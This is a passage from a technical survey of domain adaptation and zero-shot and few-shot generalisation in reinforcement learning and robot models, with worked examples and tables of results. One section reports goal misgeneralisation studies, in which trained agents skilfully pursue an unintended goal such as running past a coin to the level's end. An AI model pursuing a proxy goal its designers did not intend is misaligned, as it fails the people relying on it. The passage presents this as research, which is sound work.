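The difficulty of the problem depends on how the test contexts relate to the training contexts. Both may come from the same distribution, as in Procgen. If they don't, each factor that varies can be compared with its range in training. Suppose a warehouse robot trains with the lights at 20% to 80% of full brightness and its camera 1 to 2 metres above the floor. A test at 50% and 1.5 metres is interpolation, and a test at full brightness is extrapolation. If bright lights always went with a high camera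 in training, a bright room with a low camera combines two familiar values in an unfamiliar way, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation.

Researchers often report the generalisation gap, the average return in training minus the average return in testing. A small gap does not show that a policy performs well, since a random policy will usually have a gap near zero. Kirk and colleagues recommend test performance as the main measure. They also doubt that any method can improve generalisation for every kind of target, because a change that helps with one kind may hurt with another.

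"Zero-shot reinforcement learning" often means something different. In one common version, which Jeen (2025) describes in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, the agent learns from recorded transitions that contain no rewards. At test time it receives a reward function, either as a formula or as up to 10,000 states labelled with their rewards, and must produce a policy without further learning or planning. The task is new, but the environment may be the same. Jeen gives the example of a thermostat controller that has learned to keep a house at 22°C. The task changes if the owner now wants 18°C, and the dynamics change if the controller is moved to an office that should also be at 22°C. An unusually cold winter in the same house would be closer to domain shift in the narrow sense, because low outdoor temperatures would occur more often.

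### Learning to see before learning to act

Higgins and colleagues built DARLA, an agent that relies on features whose meaning stays the same across domains, such as separate features for the object and the room. It is trained and used in three stages.

In the first stage, the agent learns to see. It collects images without any rewards and trains a $\beta$-VAE, a network with an encoder that compresses each image $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$ and a decoder that reconstructs the image from them. Training maximises

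$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z \mid x)}\left[\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(q_\phi(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The first term is high when the reconstruction is accurate. The second penalizes how far the encoder's output $q_\phi(z \mid x)$ departs from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, in which all the numbers are independent. Without this penalty, the encoder could mix object and room in every number. Setting $\beta$ above 1 strengthens the penalty on carrying information, and the code that maximizes the objective then tends to represent independent factors in separate numbers.

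The penalty can also remove important details. In one environment, objects disappeared from the reconstructions because they covered few pixels. Higgins and colleagues solved this by comparing the features another network extracted from the original and the reconstruction, instead of comparing their pixels.

In the second stage, the agent learns to act in the source domain, using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on top of the frozen encoder. In the third, it acts in the target domain without further training.

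One experiment used a three-dimensional game with pink and green rooms. The agent earned a point for picking up a can or a balloon and lost one for a hat or a cake. While it learned to act, it saw hats and cans only in green rooms, and the test put them in pink rooms. In a second experiment, an agent learned in simulation to reach for an object with a robot arm. It was then tested either in simulation, with new object colours and camera angles, or on a real arm.

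The median improvement in the target domains, across tasks and algorithms, was 270.3% compared with the same reinforcement-learning algorithms without DARLA's vision system. Higgins and colleagues also call this a "2.7 times improvement", so it is unclear whether the typical score was 2.7 or 3.7 times the baseline.

The comparisons with other encoders reveal more about why DARLA worked. An encoder that saw the same images but mixed the factors together transferred significantly worse, so extra images alone do not explain the gain. Across encoders with different values of $\beta$, scores for separating the factors had a correlation of 0.6 with transfer performance in the game. Letting the encoder keep learning during the second stage removed much of the benefit for the A3C algorithm but not for DQN.

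The game agent had never received a reward for a can in a pink room, but it had seen one, because its first-stage images showed every type of object in every room. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that the first stage needs enough variety to separate the factors. That is a substantial requirement for a designer who does not know what the target looks like.

In *Domain Adaptation In Reinforcement Learning Via Latent Unified State Representation*, Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2021) later tested DARLA on altered versions of a car-racing game. With $\beta = 30$, it scored 851 in the source domain and between 807 and 835 in three versions with new colours. It scored below zero in three versions that also contained new patterns, such as a red blob at a fixed place on the screen. In a more realistic driving simulator, its score fell from 842 in the evening to 194 at noon and 188 in heavy rain.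 Xing and colleagues suggest that the encoder had discarded too much information from these complicated images.

They also point out that a policy can still use the room after the encoding separates it from the object, because the numbers that describe the domain are still part of the input. In their racing experiments, DARLA's transfer became worse as training in the source continued. Their own method, LUSR, splits the encoding into a part that varies between domains and a part that does not, and gives the policy only the second part. The policy kept at least 97% of its source score in four altered versions of the racing game, but this was not a strict zero-shot test because the encoder had trained on images from those versions. In two versions that were new to the encoder, the policy kept 84% and 99%.

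### When matching features cannot help

LUSR belongs to a large family of methods that look for features with the same distribution in both domains. A theorem about classifiers explains the appeal of this idea and also where it breaks down. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every classifier $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

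$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the error rates in the source and target. The distance $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ compares how often two classifiers disagree on source inputs and on target inputs, and is twice the largest difference that any pair in $\mathcal{H}$ can produce. The last term, $\lambda$, is the joint error: the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves. (An estimate of the distance from finite samples adds another term, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

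To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest joint error. On target inputs, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ higher on target inputs than on source inputs. On source inputs, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

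If $h$ has a source error of 2%, half the distance is 5% and $\lambda$ is 1%, the target error is at most 8%. Labelled source data are enough to estimate the source error. Unlabelled inputs from both domains are enough for the distance, which researchers approximate by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. This suggests finding features that make the two domains indistinguishable, then minimising the source error. But $\lambda$ depends on the correct answers in the target, and this method can increase it.

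*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where each input is a single number. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the right label is 1 above −½ and 0 below. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the right label is 1 below 1½ and 0 above. The rule "answer 1 between −½ and 1½" is always right in both domains, so $\lambda = 0$. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both domains uniform between 0 and 1, so the distance between them is zero. But the right label is now 1 above ½ in the source and 1 below ½ in the target. Any classifier that uses these features is right in one domain and wrong in the other at every point, so its two error rates always add up to 1, and reducing its source error increases its target error.

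Here $\lambda$ has risen from 0 to 1, and the bound still holds but is useless. The same happens to the robot with two doors in change C, where the named door becomes the locked one. The signs look exactly as they did before, so their features already match, but every policy that does well in the source must do badly in the target.

Matching feature distributions across domains can cause errors even when the change in proportions is itself harmless. In change A, the sign says "left" in 90% of trials instead of 50%, and a robot that reads signs correctly loses nothing. But suppose the source and target images differ in some background detail, and an encoder uses that detail to give its features the same distribution in both domains. A policy that is always correct in the source picks left half of the time. Because the features have the same distribution in the target, it picks left half of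 the time there too. Left is correct in 90% of target trials, so the policy must be wrong in at least 40% of them.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) states a general version of this result. If the features match exactly and the source error is zero, then under any algorithm the target error is at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the source and target label distributions, a measure of how much they differ. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) shows that removing details to bring two domains closer can add an error that nobody can observe without target labels.

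These results assume independent inputs, but an agent's inputs are not independent. The negative result extends to agents more easily than the guarantee does. If the correct action for the same features differs between the two domains, a policy that uses only those features cannot be right in both.

### Training on more than one world

Designers who cannot find the right features in advance can try to make the wrong ones useless. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new parameters $\theta$ at the start of each run, such as colours, textures, lights and camera positions, usually uniformly from some range $\Theta$. The agent then maximises its average return:

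$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mathrm{Unif}(\Theta)}\left[J(\pi, \theta)\right]$$

If oranges appear in rooms of every colour during training, a policy that seeks oranges only in blue rooms earns less reward than one that seeks them in any room, so training favours policies that ignore wall colour. Designers can randomise friction or mass in the same way. Kirk and colleagues explain that a wide range of simulated contexts also makes the real world more likely to resemble one of them.

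Jeen notes that this requires a simulator already close to reality, which many problems lack. Xing and colleagues add that the burden grows with the number of factors. Six factors with ten values each make a million combinations. The agent doesn't need to see all of them, but it must see enough to learn that the factors vary independently.

Image augmentation needs no control over the simulator. The algorithm alters images the agent has already collected, for example by shifting them a few pixels, changing their colours or blending in an unrelated picture. It does not change the recorded actions and rewards, so the agent learns to treat the original and the altered image the same way.

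This works only if the alteration does not change the right action. Training with random colours can teach a robot to ignore wallpaper, but it is a terrible way to teach a car about traffic lights, because their colour determines what the car should do. The strength of the alteration also matters. Jeen discusses a version that rescales recorded states to imitate new dynamics. The scaling has to be large enough to make a difference but small enough to keep the result physically possible, and researchers still set the limits separately for each task.

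The RL-ViGen benchmark tests several methods of this kind under unfamiliar visual conditions with no further training. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed its 2023 results in 2026. The table shows what fraction of its training success rate each method lost on Adroit, a set of simulated robot-hand tasks. SVEA, SGQN and SRM rely on forms of augmentation, while PIE-G takes its visual features from a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs.

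| Method | Success in training | Loss, hard colour changes | Loss, easy camera changes | Loss, hard camera changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86% | 30% | 17% | 81% |
| SGQN | 89% | 64% | 18% | 43% |
| SRM | 67% | 45% | 9% | 81% |
| SVEA | 51% | 55% | 18% | 81% |
| VRL3 | 90% | 100% | 32% | 76% |
| CURL | 86% | 99% | 29% | 73% |

The losses are approximate because the training figures are estimates. PIE-G held up best under hard colour changes but, like most of the other methods, lost far more when the camera moved a long way than when it moved a little. This is probably because recolouring or shifting a flat image does not reproduce the effects of moving a camera, which changes the apparent shape of objects and makes some hide others.

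Success in training was a poor predictor of performance in unseen domains. VRL3 had the highest training success rate but never succeeded with new colours, even in the easy version of the test.

Driving results from the same benchmark show how narrow robustness can be. SRM lost only 3% of its training return under easy changes of weather and lighting, but 51% under hard ones and 86% on unfamiliar road layouts. SVEA slightly exceeded its training return under the easy changes but lost 96% on the new layouts. DrQ had the smallest percentage loss on those layouts, at 58%, but its training return was only 38, compared with about 90 for SRM and SVEA. Its return on the new layouts was 16, only slightly above SRM's 13.

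On simulated Unitree robots that had to stand and walk, every method tested zero-shot lost at least 47% of its training return under easy visual changes and at least 69% under hard ones.

### Preparing for the worst environment

Randomisation and augmentation both maximise an average, so a policy can score well and still fail badly in a rare domain. Worst-case optimisation replaces the average with a minimum over a set of environments $\mathcal{C}$:

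$$\max_\pi \; \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \; J(\pi, c)$$

In practice, training alternates between searching for the environment in which the current policy does worst and improving the policy there. Robust reinforcement learning, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a special case of zero-shot generalisation, takes this approach.

Suppose one policy for the robot with two doors obeys 80% of "left" signs and all "right" signs, while another obeys 88% of both. In the source domain, where the two signs are equally common, the first policy succeeds 90% of the time and the second 88%. If the proportions could be anything, the first policy's worst case is a domain with only "left" signs, where it succeeds 80% of the time and the second still succeeds 88% of the time. The max-min objective therefore favours the second policy, although its success rate in the source domain is two percentage points lower.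 That seems a reasonable trade-off if the proportions are unknown.

Robustness requires giving up much more return if the set includes change C. A policy that follows the sign with probability $q$ then succeeds with probability $q$ in the source domain and $1-q$ in the target. The minimum of the two is highest at $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so the most robust policy ignores the sign and picks either door with equal probability, which gives up half of the return in the source domain. If there is only a 1% chance that the doors have been switched, following the sign would succeed 99% of the time on average, while picking at random would succeed 50% of the time.

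The main difficulty is therefore choosing $\mathcal{C}$. The guarantee doesn't cover environments outside the set, and every harsh environment inside it can make the policy more cautious everywhere. One compromise is to maximise the average over only the worst environments, for example the worst 10%. Another is to keep the average over all environments but train more on those where training helps most. Jeen describes methods that choose simulator settings in this way. One of them trained a robotic hand in simulation to solve Rubik's cubes from starting positions it had not seen.

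### Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

Agents built on language models have a similar problem, since developers train them on a few environments and users apply them to many others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on one text environment at a time and tested it on others. The environments were WebShop (an online shop), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), ALFWorld (household chores) and SciWorld (laboratory experiments). They share a feature space only in the weak sense that all their inputs are text.

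Liu and colleagues looked for properties of the training environment that correlated with better performance in other environments. Realism did not seem to matter much, since training on the abstract Sokoban preserved other skills better than training on the more realistic ALFWorld. State information richness and planning complexity looked more promising. They measured richness by the average length of the text that describes a state (about 3,100 characters in Sokoban and 1,600 in ALFWorld), and planning complexity by the number of steps per run. With only four environments, many other properties could fit the same ranking, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative.

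They therefore tested the effect of richness by adding irrelevant text to the state, such as a remark that a wall is blue, in about half of the training runs. The table gives success rates in environments other than the one used for training.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | After training | After training with added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | WebShop | 34.4% | 15.2% | 23.8% |
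| ALFWorld | Sokoban | 12.5% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | 25.8% | 10.8% | 17.8% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | 12.5% | 12.8% | 11.0% |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | 25.8% | 20.5% | 21.2% |
| Sokoban | WebShop | 34.4% | 15.0% | 24.8% |

In four of the six cases, training on one environment made the agent worse at another, and the added text recovered only part of the loss. The text's effect is better described as less forgetting than as new ability.

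The WebShop rows are also not strictly zero-shot. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop, so Liu and colleagues trained it there for 20 steps before the experiment. A second starting model had already been trained on examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. Sokoban is the only environment that neither model had been trained on beforehand. The added text lowered the first model's success rate there, as the table shows, but raised the second model's from 9.8% to 11.0% after training on ALFWorld and from 9.0% to 11.8% after training on WebShop.

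Step-by-step reasoning before acting had a larger effect in some cases. After training on ALFWorld, the second model succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks with reasoning and 1.0% without it. The first model, also trained on ALFWorld, did slightly better on ALFWorld itself without reasoning (77% compared with 73%), but that version transferred worse, so a developer who looked only at the training environment would have chosen the wrong version for transfer.

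### Capable agents with the wrong goal

All the results so far measure how much return an agent loses in a new domain, but not what the agent is trying to do there. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) studied this with CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

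The reward function was correct, but getting the coin and getting to the end earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in the training data favoured the intended goal. This is the same problem as the oranges in blue rooms, except that here the confusion is about which goal to pursue.

A fall in return would not reveal this. Suppose two agents each collect the coin in half of the test levels. One tries to reach it every time and falls into a pit in the other half. The other always runs safely to the end and gets the coin only when it is in the way. Their returns are identical, but the first agent needs to get better at jumping, while the second needs training levels in which the coin and the end are in different places. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to record where each agent goes. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in even a small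 share of training levels made the failure much less common, but this remedy works only if the designer has thought of the confusion in advance.

Later work found the same pattern in other systems. *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes a language model that learned from examples to ask for the values of unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When an expression had no unknowns, the model still asked a needless question before answering.

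The learned goal can also be more complicated than "the coin" or "the end". In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined an agent trained in mazes with cheese near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. They found parts of the network that tracked the cheese's position, and they could partly control where the agent went by changing the activity there.

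## Few-shot domain adaptation: learning from a little target experience

A little target experience lets an agent correct some of the guesses about the target domain that a zero-shot policy relies on. But a modern policy can have billions of parameters, and a handful of episodes cannot determine them all. Few-shot methods differ mainly in what they update using the new data.

### What counts as "few"

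"Few" has no standard unit. A budget can be measured in expert demonstrations, episodes that the agent runs itself, individual transitions or unlabelled images, and results are comparable only at equal budgets.

The number of target demonstrations can make a large difference for vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, adapted one such model, $\pi_{0.5}$, to new camera positions in LIBERO, a benchmark of 40 simulated tasks such as placing a bowl on a plate. With one demonstration of each task from the new position, their best method, FLA, succeeded 90.8% of the time. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Arithmetic*, reproduced this result, then used only one demonstration for each of the five scenes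 in which the tasks take place. FLA's success rate fell to 74.3%. Both teams call their setting "one-shot", although the first used 40 demonstrations and the second used 5.

Five demonstrations are also more data than they sound. One set of five used for the same benchmark in *VLA-ZO* (Kim, Kim and Gong, 2026) contains 1,085 observation-action pairs.

The kind of feedback matters as much as the amount. Suppose the robot with two doors meets change C, where the sign now names the locked door. If the robot knows that the sign either always names the open door or always names the locked one, a single reward is enough. It tries the named door, earns nothing, and from then on takes the door the sign doesn't name. Without rewards, it could not detect the change. In change B, where the sign has a new colour, unlabelled images might be enough, since the robot only has to learn to read the new signs.

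Finally, evaluations differ in whether they count performance during adaptation. Some experiments let the agent practise and score only the adapted policy, but a robot in a customer's kitchen is already working while it adapts. Balloch uses one measure of each kind. Adaptive efficiency is the number of steps from the change until performance settles, however poor performance is during those steps. It leaves out runs that never settle, so a method that usually fails but occasionally adapts quickly can score well. The other measure adds the agent's final reward before the change to the area under its reward curve afterwards, so a long slump lowers the score.

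### Fine-tuning a trained policy

Fine-tuning is ordinary training that starts from the source policy. Its inputs are the trained parameters $\theta_0$ and some target data, and it repeats the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(\theta)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With demonstrations, the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$ measures how far the policy's actions are from the expert's. With rewards, it is a reinforcement-learning loss.

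The usual failure is overfitting, because many parameter settings reproduce a few demonstrations perfectly but most of them perform poorly on everything else. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned all of $\pi_{0.5}$'s parameters on five demonstrations from a new camera position, and its average success rate over the 40 tasks fell from 54.5% to 31.5%. The model did far better on the demonstrated tasks than on the others, and further training lowered the average further.

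One remedy is to train fewer parameters. Li and colleagues tried a very small correction, called FTM, to the features $F$ that the image encoder produces:

$$\hat{F} = (1 + \gamma) \odot F + \beta$$

The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ scale and shift each feature by the same amounts in every image. They have 2,048 entries each, so fine-tuning adjusts only 4,096 numbers. Fine-tuning on 40 demonstrations raised the success rate from 48.5% to 87.1%.

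FLA changes the encoder itself by freezing each weight matrix $W$ and adding a trainable product $BA$ of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a product of rank 16, this means training 32,000 numbers instead of a million. FLA trains 4.7 million parameters in total and achieves a success rate of 90.8%. Applying the same technique (LoRA) to the whole model trains 467 million parameters and achieves 90.3%.

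### Meta-learning a starting point

Fine-tuning starts from whatever parameters source training happened to produce. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed choosing the starting point so that a few gradient steps will work well from there. Their algorithm, MAML, needs a collection of training environments, which may differ in any part of the decision process. For each environment $i$, an inner update adapts the parameters as fine-tuning would:

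$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$$

An outer update then changes the starting point to reduce the losses after adaptation:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\, \nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i')$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. Suppose a policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and is trained on two environments with losses $\mathcal{L}_A = \theta^2$ and $\mathcal{L}_B = 4(\theta - 1)^2$. Without adaptation, $\theta = 0.8$ minimizes the total loss. This is close to B's optimum because B's loss weights squared errors four times as heavily.

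Let $\alpha = 0.1$ and start from 0.8. The inner update gives $0.8 - 0.1 \times 1.6 = 0.64$ in A and $0.8 + 0.1 \times 1.6 = 0.96$ in B. From any starting point, one inner step removes 20% of the error in A and 80% of the error in B, where the loss is steeper. The total loss after adaptation is therefore $0.64\,\theta^2 + 0.16\,(\theta - 1)^2$. Its gradient at 0.8 is 0.96, so with $\beta = 0.5$ the outer update moves the starting point to $0.8 - 0.48 = 0.32$. Further updates converge to 0.2.

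| Starting point | Total loss before adaptation | Total loss after one inner step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (best without adaptation) | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 0.32 (after one outer update) | 1.95 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 (best with one inner step) | 2.60 | 0.13 |

MAML moves the initial parameters towards A because the agent can correct its errors in B quickly. This makes performance much better after adaptation but more than three times worse before it, so MAML is a bad choice if poor performance in the first few episodes has serious consequences.

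In reinforcement learning, the agent runs the current policy $K$ times in the new environment and uses the rewards to estimate the inner gradient. Finn and colleagues point out that every additional gradient step needs fresh runs from the updated policy. With 20 runs per step, three steps take 60 runs. The method also depends on what the starting policy does. If none of its runs earns any reward, the basic gradient estimate is zero and the policy doesn't change. And if the target is unlike the training environments, the starting point may be no better than an ordinary one. (Other meta-learners keep the weights fixed and store new experience in the memory of a recurrent network.)

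### Learning from observations without rewards

Rewards are often missing after deployment, because someone has to build a system that measures success. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, replaced them with a training signal that the agent can produce itself. Their method, PAD, splits the policy into an encoder $\pi_e$ and a head that chooses actions from the encoder's features. A second head, $\pi_s$, uses the same features to guess which action the agent took between two successive images:

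$$L = \ell\big(a_t,\; \pi_s(\pi_e(o_t), \pi_e(o_{t+1}))\big)$$

The agent knows which action it took, so it can always compute the error $\ell$. In the source domain, it trains on this task and the rewards together. In the target domain, it has no rewards but takes one gradient step on $L$ at every time step, updating the encoder but not the action head. The hope is that learning to recognise the agent's movements in new images will also make the encoder produce features the action head can use.

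PAD beat the same agent without updates on all nine simulated control tasks with random new colours, by 2% to 31%, and beat domain randomisation on six. The updates also accumulate. On a walking task, the improvement was 15% in episodes of normal length and 44% in episodes ten times as long.

Hansen and colleagues then moved policies from simulation to a real robot arm that had to push a cube to a target. On a patterned tablecloth, which also increased friction, the arm succeeded in 16 of 25 runs (64%) without updates and 22 of 25 (88%) with them.

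The method fails when the self-supervised task doesn't suit the main one. In a three-dimensional maze, predicting the action was a poor choice, and predicting how far an image had been rotated worked better. The table gives average returns, where higher is better.

| What changed in the maze | Guess the action: no updates | With updates | Guess the rotation: no updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
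| Walls | −302 | −428 | −206 | −74 |
| Floor | −47 | −530 | −294 | −209 |
| Ceiling | 166 | −508 | 128 | 281 |
| Lights | 239 | −460 | −84 | 312 |

Updating on the wrong task turned two positive returns into large negative ones. The agent could not have detected this in the target domain, since it received no rewards there and was optimising $L$ as intended, so a designer would have to pick the right task in advance.

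### Estimating what changed

A different approach is to leave the policy alone and measure how the target differs from the source. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *AdaRL*, assume that a new domain usually changes only a few things. They describe each domain $k$ with a small set of change variables $\kappa_k$, which are constant within the domain. Without the noise terms, their model is

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \kappa_k^s), \qquad o_t = g(s_t, \kappa_k^o), \qquad r_t = h(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \kappa_k^r)$$

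The functions $f$, $g$ and $h$ are the same in every domain. The model is factored, meaning each component of the state has its own equation, with a list of zeros and ones marking which variables affect that component.

AdaRL first learns this model from several source domains. It then discards the variables that can never affect a reward and trains one policy $\pi(s, \kappa)$ that takes the remaining change variables as inputs. In the target, it collects a few samples, estimates $\kappa$ from them, and passes the estimate to the policy, keeping every other parameter fixed. For example, a policy trained under several strengths of gravity needs only an estimate of the new strength to adjust how hard it pushes.

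Adapting to a change in appearance requires even less. Once the agent has worked out the state, the best action doesn't depend on $\kappa^o$, so the agent needs that variable only to interpret its images.

Huang and colleagues tested this on Cartpole, where a moving cart balances a pole, and on the video game Pong, using 50 samples from each target domain. They compared it with a fixed model trained on all source domains together and with an agent trained entirely in the target domain.

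| Change | Inside the source range? | Fixed model | AdaRL | Trained in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, gravity | Yes | 1,099 | 2,218 | 2,486 |
| Cartpole, gravity | No | 205 | 508 | 694 |
| Cartpole, mass of cart | Yes | 749 | 2,260 | 2,678 |
| Cartpole, mass of cart | No | 371 | 1,002 | 1,406 |
| Pong, colour | No | 8.3 | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| Pong, image size | No | 6.6 | 17.8 | 19.0 |

Only the Pong rows are clear cases of domain shift in the narrow sense. In Pong, AdaRL scored within about 6% of full target training, even outside the source range. In Cartpole, where the physics changed, it reached 84% to 89% of the full-training score inside the source range and 71% to 73% outside it. Scores varied a lot between runs, and for gravity inside the source range, AdaRL's lead over two meta-learning methods, CAVIA and PEARL, was not statistically significant.

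The amount of target data is also unclear. Huang and colleagues describe collecting it as "a few rollouts", so 50 samples may mean 50 runs. Preparation took a lot of data too. For Cartpole, they collected 10,000 runs of 40 steps in each source domain.

AdaRL can only estimate kinds of change that occurred in the source domains. If only gravity varied there and the target has a longer pole, no change variable represents pole length. The method would presumably choose the gravity value that best fits the new data, and the policy would act on that incorrect estimate.

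### Robots with a new camera

Kang and colleagues combine fine-tuning with the idea of isolating the change. Their method, DART, fine-tunes the robot model twice from the same weights $\theta_0$: on a demonstration from the new camera, and on a demonstration of the same task from the old one. Call the resulting changes in the weights $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{old}}$. Both contain whatever the model learned about that task, so subtracting one from the other should leave mostly the effect of the camera:

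$$\theta^* = \theta_0 + 0.8\,(\Delta_{\text{new}} - \Delta_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose the task moves one weight by 5 and the camera moves another by 1. Then $\Delta_{\text{new}} = (5, 1)$ and $\Delta_{\text{old}} = (5, 0)$, so their difference is $(0, 1)$. Ordinary fine-tuning would have added the 5 as well. The full method also filters out directions in which the two changes don't match, but this adds only about one percentage point.

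The table gives success rates over all 40 LIBERO tasks with $\pi_{0.5}$. RETAIN, from *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025), averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | Demonstrations | Small camera shift | Medium | Large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0 | 88.3% | 63.9% | 11.3% | 54.5% |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 5 | 43.4% | 33.3% | 17.8% | 31.5% |
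| RETAIN | 5 | 87.4% | 72.4% | 48.9% | 69.6% |
| FLA | 5 | 92.2% | 76.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |
| DART | 5 | 92.0% | 80.8% | 64.4% | 79.1% |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 1,716 | 93.7% | 91.9% | 90.9% | 92.2% |

With five demonstrations, plain fine-tuning helped only where the original policy was nearly useless. DART did about as well as training on the full dataset for small camera shifts, but was still 26 points behind for large ones. DART also benefited from trial episodes that the table doesn't count. Kang and colleagues ran these from the medium camera position to choose the factor 0.8, and they tuned the other methods the same way.

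On a real robot arm with a new camera position, DART used one demonstration of stacking a cube to raise the average success rate on five tasks from 43.3% to 81.7%, compared with 55.0% for FLA. The demonstrated task improved less than some others. Cube stacking rose from 2 successes in 12 to 5, while placing a lemon on a plate rose from 4 to 11. This fits the claim that DART transfers knowledge of the camera rather than the task, though stacking may simply need more precision.

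DART depends on a matching demonstration from the old camera. When Kang and colleagues subtracted the change for a randomly chosen task instead, success at the medium shift was 58% to 63%, slightly worse than with no adaptation.

Computation can also limit adaptation. Fine-tuning normally stores intermediate results for every layer to compute gradients. For $\pi_{0.5}$ with batches of 64, Kim and colleagues measured 54.7 GiB of memory for fine-tuning and 27.7 GiB for forward passes alone. A robot's own computer may have only enough memory for forward passes. Their method, VLA-ZO, changes the parameters slightly in random directions and compares the losses, which avoids storing intermediate results but requires many forward passes.

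With 64 directions per update, the basic version took almost 43 hours. Kim and colleagues reduced this to 78 minutes by adapting only the part of the model that produces actions, which let the software process each demonstration image once and reuse the result. Average success rose from 48.3% to 63.6% with five demonstrations. Using 16 directions instead reduced the time to 25 minutes, and success rose to 58.2%. They also ran FLA and DART with this kind of gradient estimate and 16 directions, and FLA scored 56.6% while DART scored 54.2%. DART therefore does not outperform FLA under every limit on computation.

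Researchers disagree about why a new camera causes failure. Li and colleagues argue that the image encoder misrepresents positions in space while the rest of the model still works, and their 4,096-number correction seems to support this. But Kim and colleagues froze the encoder and adapted the action part, which worked about as well as adapting the encoder (58% compared with 57%). A repair in one part of a network can compensate for a fault in another, so a successful repair is weak evidence about where the fault is.

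A policy can handle some camera changes without being adapted. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) describes software that reconstructs the view the old camera would have had and feeds it to the unchanged policy. The software needs no new demonstrations, but it adds about 30 milliseconds per frame and can fail when the new view is far from the old one.

### Training during use

Demonstrations help only until the camera moves again. Several methods from 2026 therefore let robot models learn as they work, as PAD does.

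*Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies to models that predict a future image before they act. A few steps later, the robot has the real image and can train on the difference between the two. The method samples several possible actions at each step and trains on the pair of images only if the actions agree closely, since disagreement suggests uncertainty. In *TTT-VLA* (2026), the robot adjusts only a latent prompt, a list of numbers that the policy receives as an extra input. The training signal comes from an auxiliary task that was also used to train the model before deployment. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards the robot at each step for estimated progress on its task. This reward is closer to the real objective, but errors in the estimate can teach the robot the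 wrong behaviour.

Adapting a robot model during use does not always improve its performance. Kang and colleagues tested SCALE, which adjusts the model's behaviour without further training, on the LIBERO camera shifts. The model $\pi_0$-FAST succeeded 73.0% of the time with SCALE and 73.4% with no adaptation. DART reached 79.4% with its five demonstrations.

### What a small sample leaves out

An agent that gathers its own data sees only the places its policy takes it. Balloch trained agents in a grid world where stepping on lava ended the run with a penalty. The lava then became safe, which opened a shortcut to the goal. Agents found the shortcut with some exploration methods but never with others. In another experiment, DreamerV2, which learns a model of its environment and practises inside it, also never found the shortcut.

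Changes that break the old behaviour are easier to notice. In another of Balloch's environments, a yellow key opens a door before the change and a blue key opens it afterwards. The agent has a reason to try something else because its usual plan stops working. With the safe lava, the old route still earns the same reward, and the agent's data contains no sign of a better one. The exploration experiments ran for millions of steps, so an agent limited to ten episodes would have much less chance of finding the shortcut.

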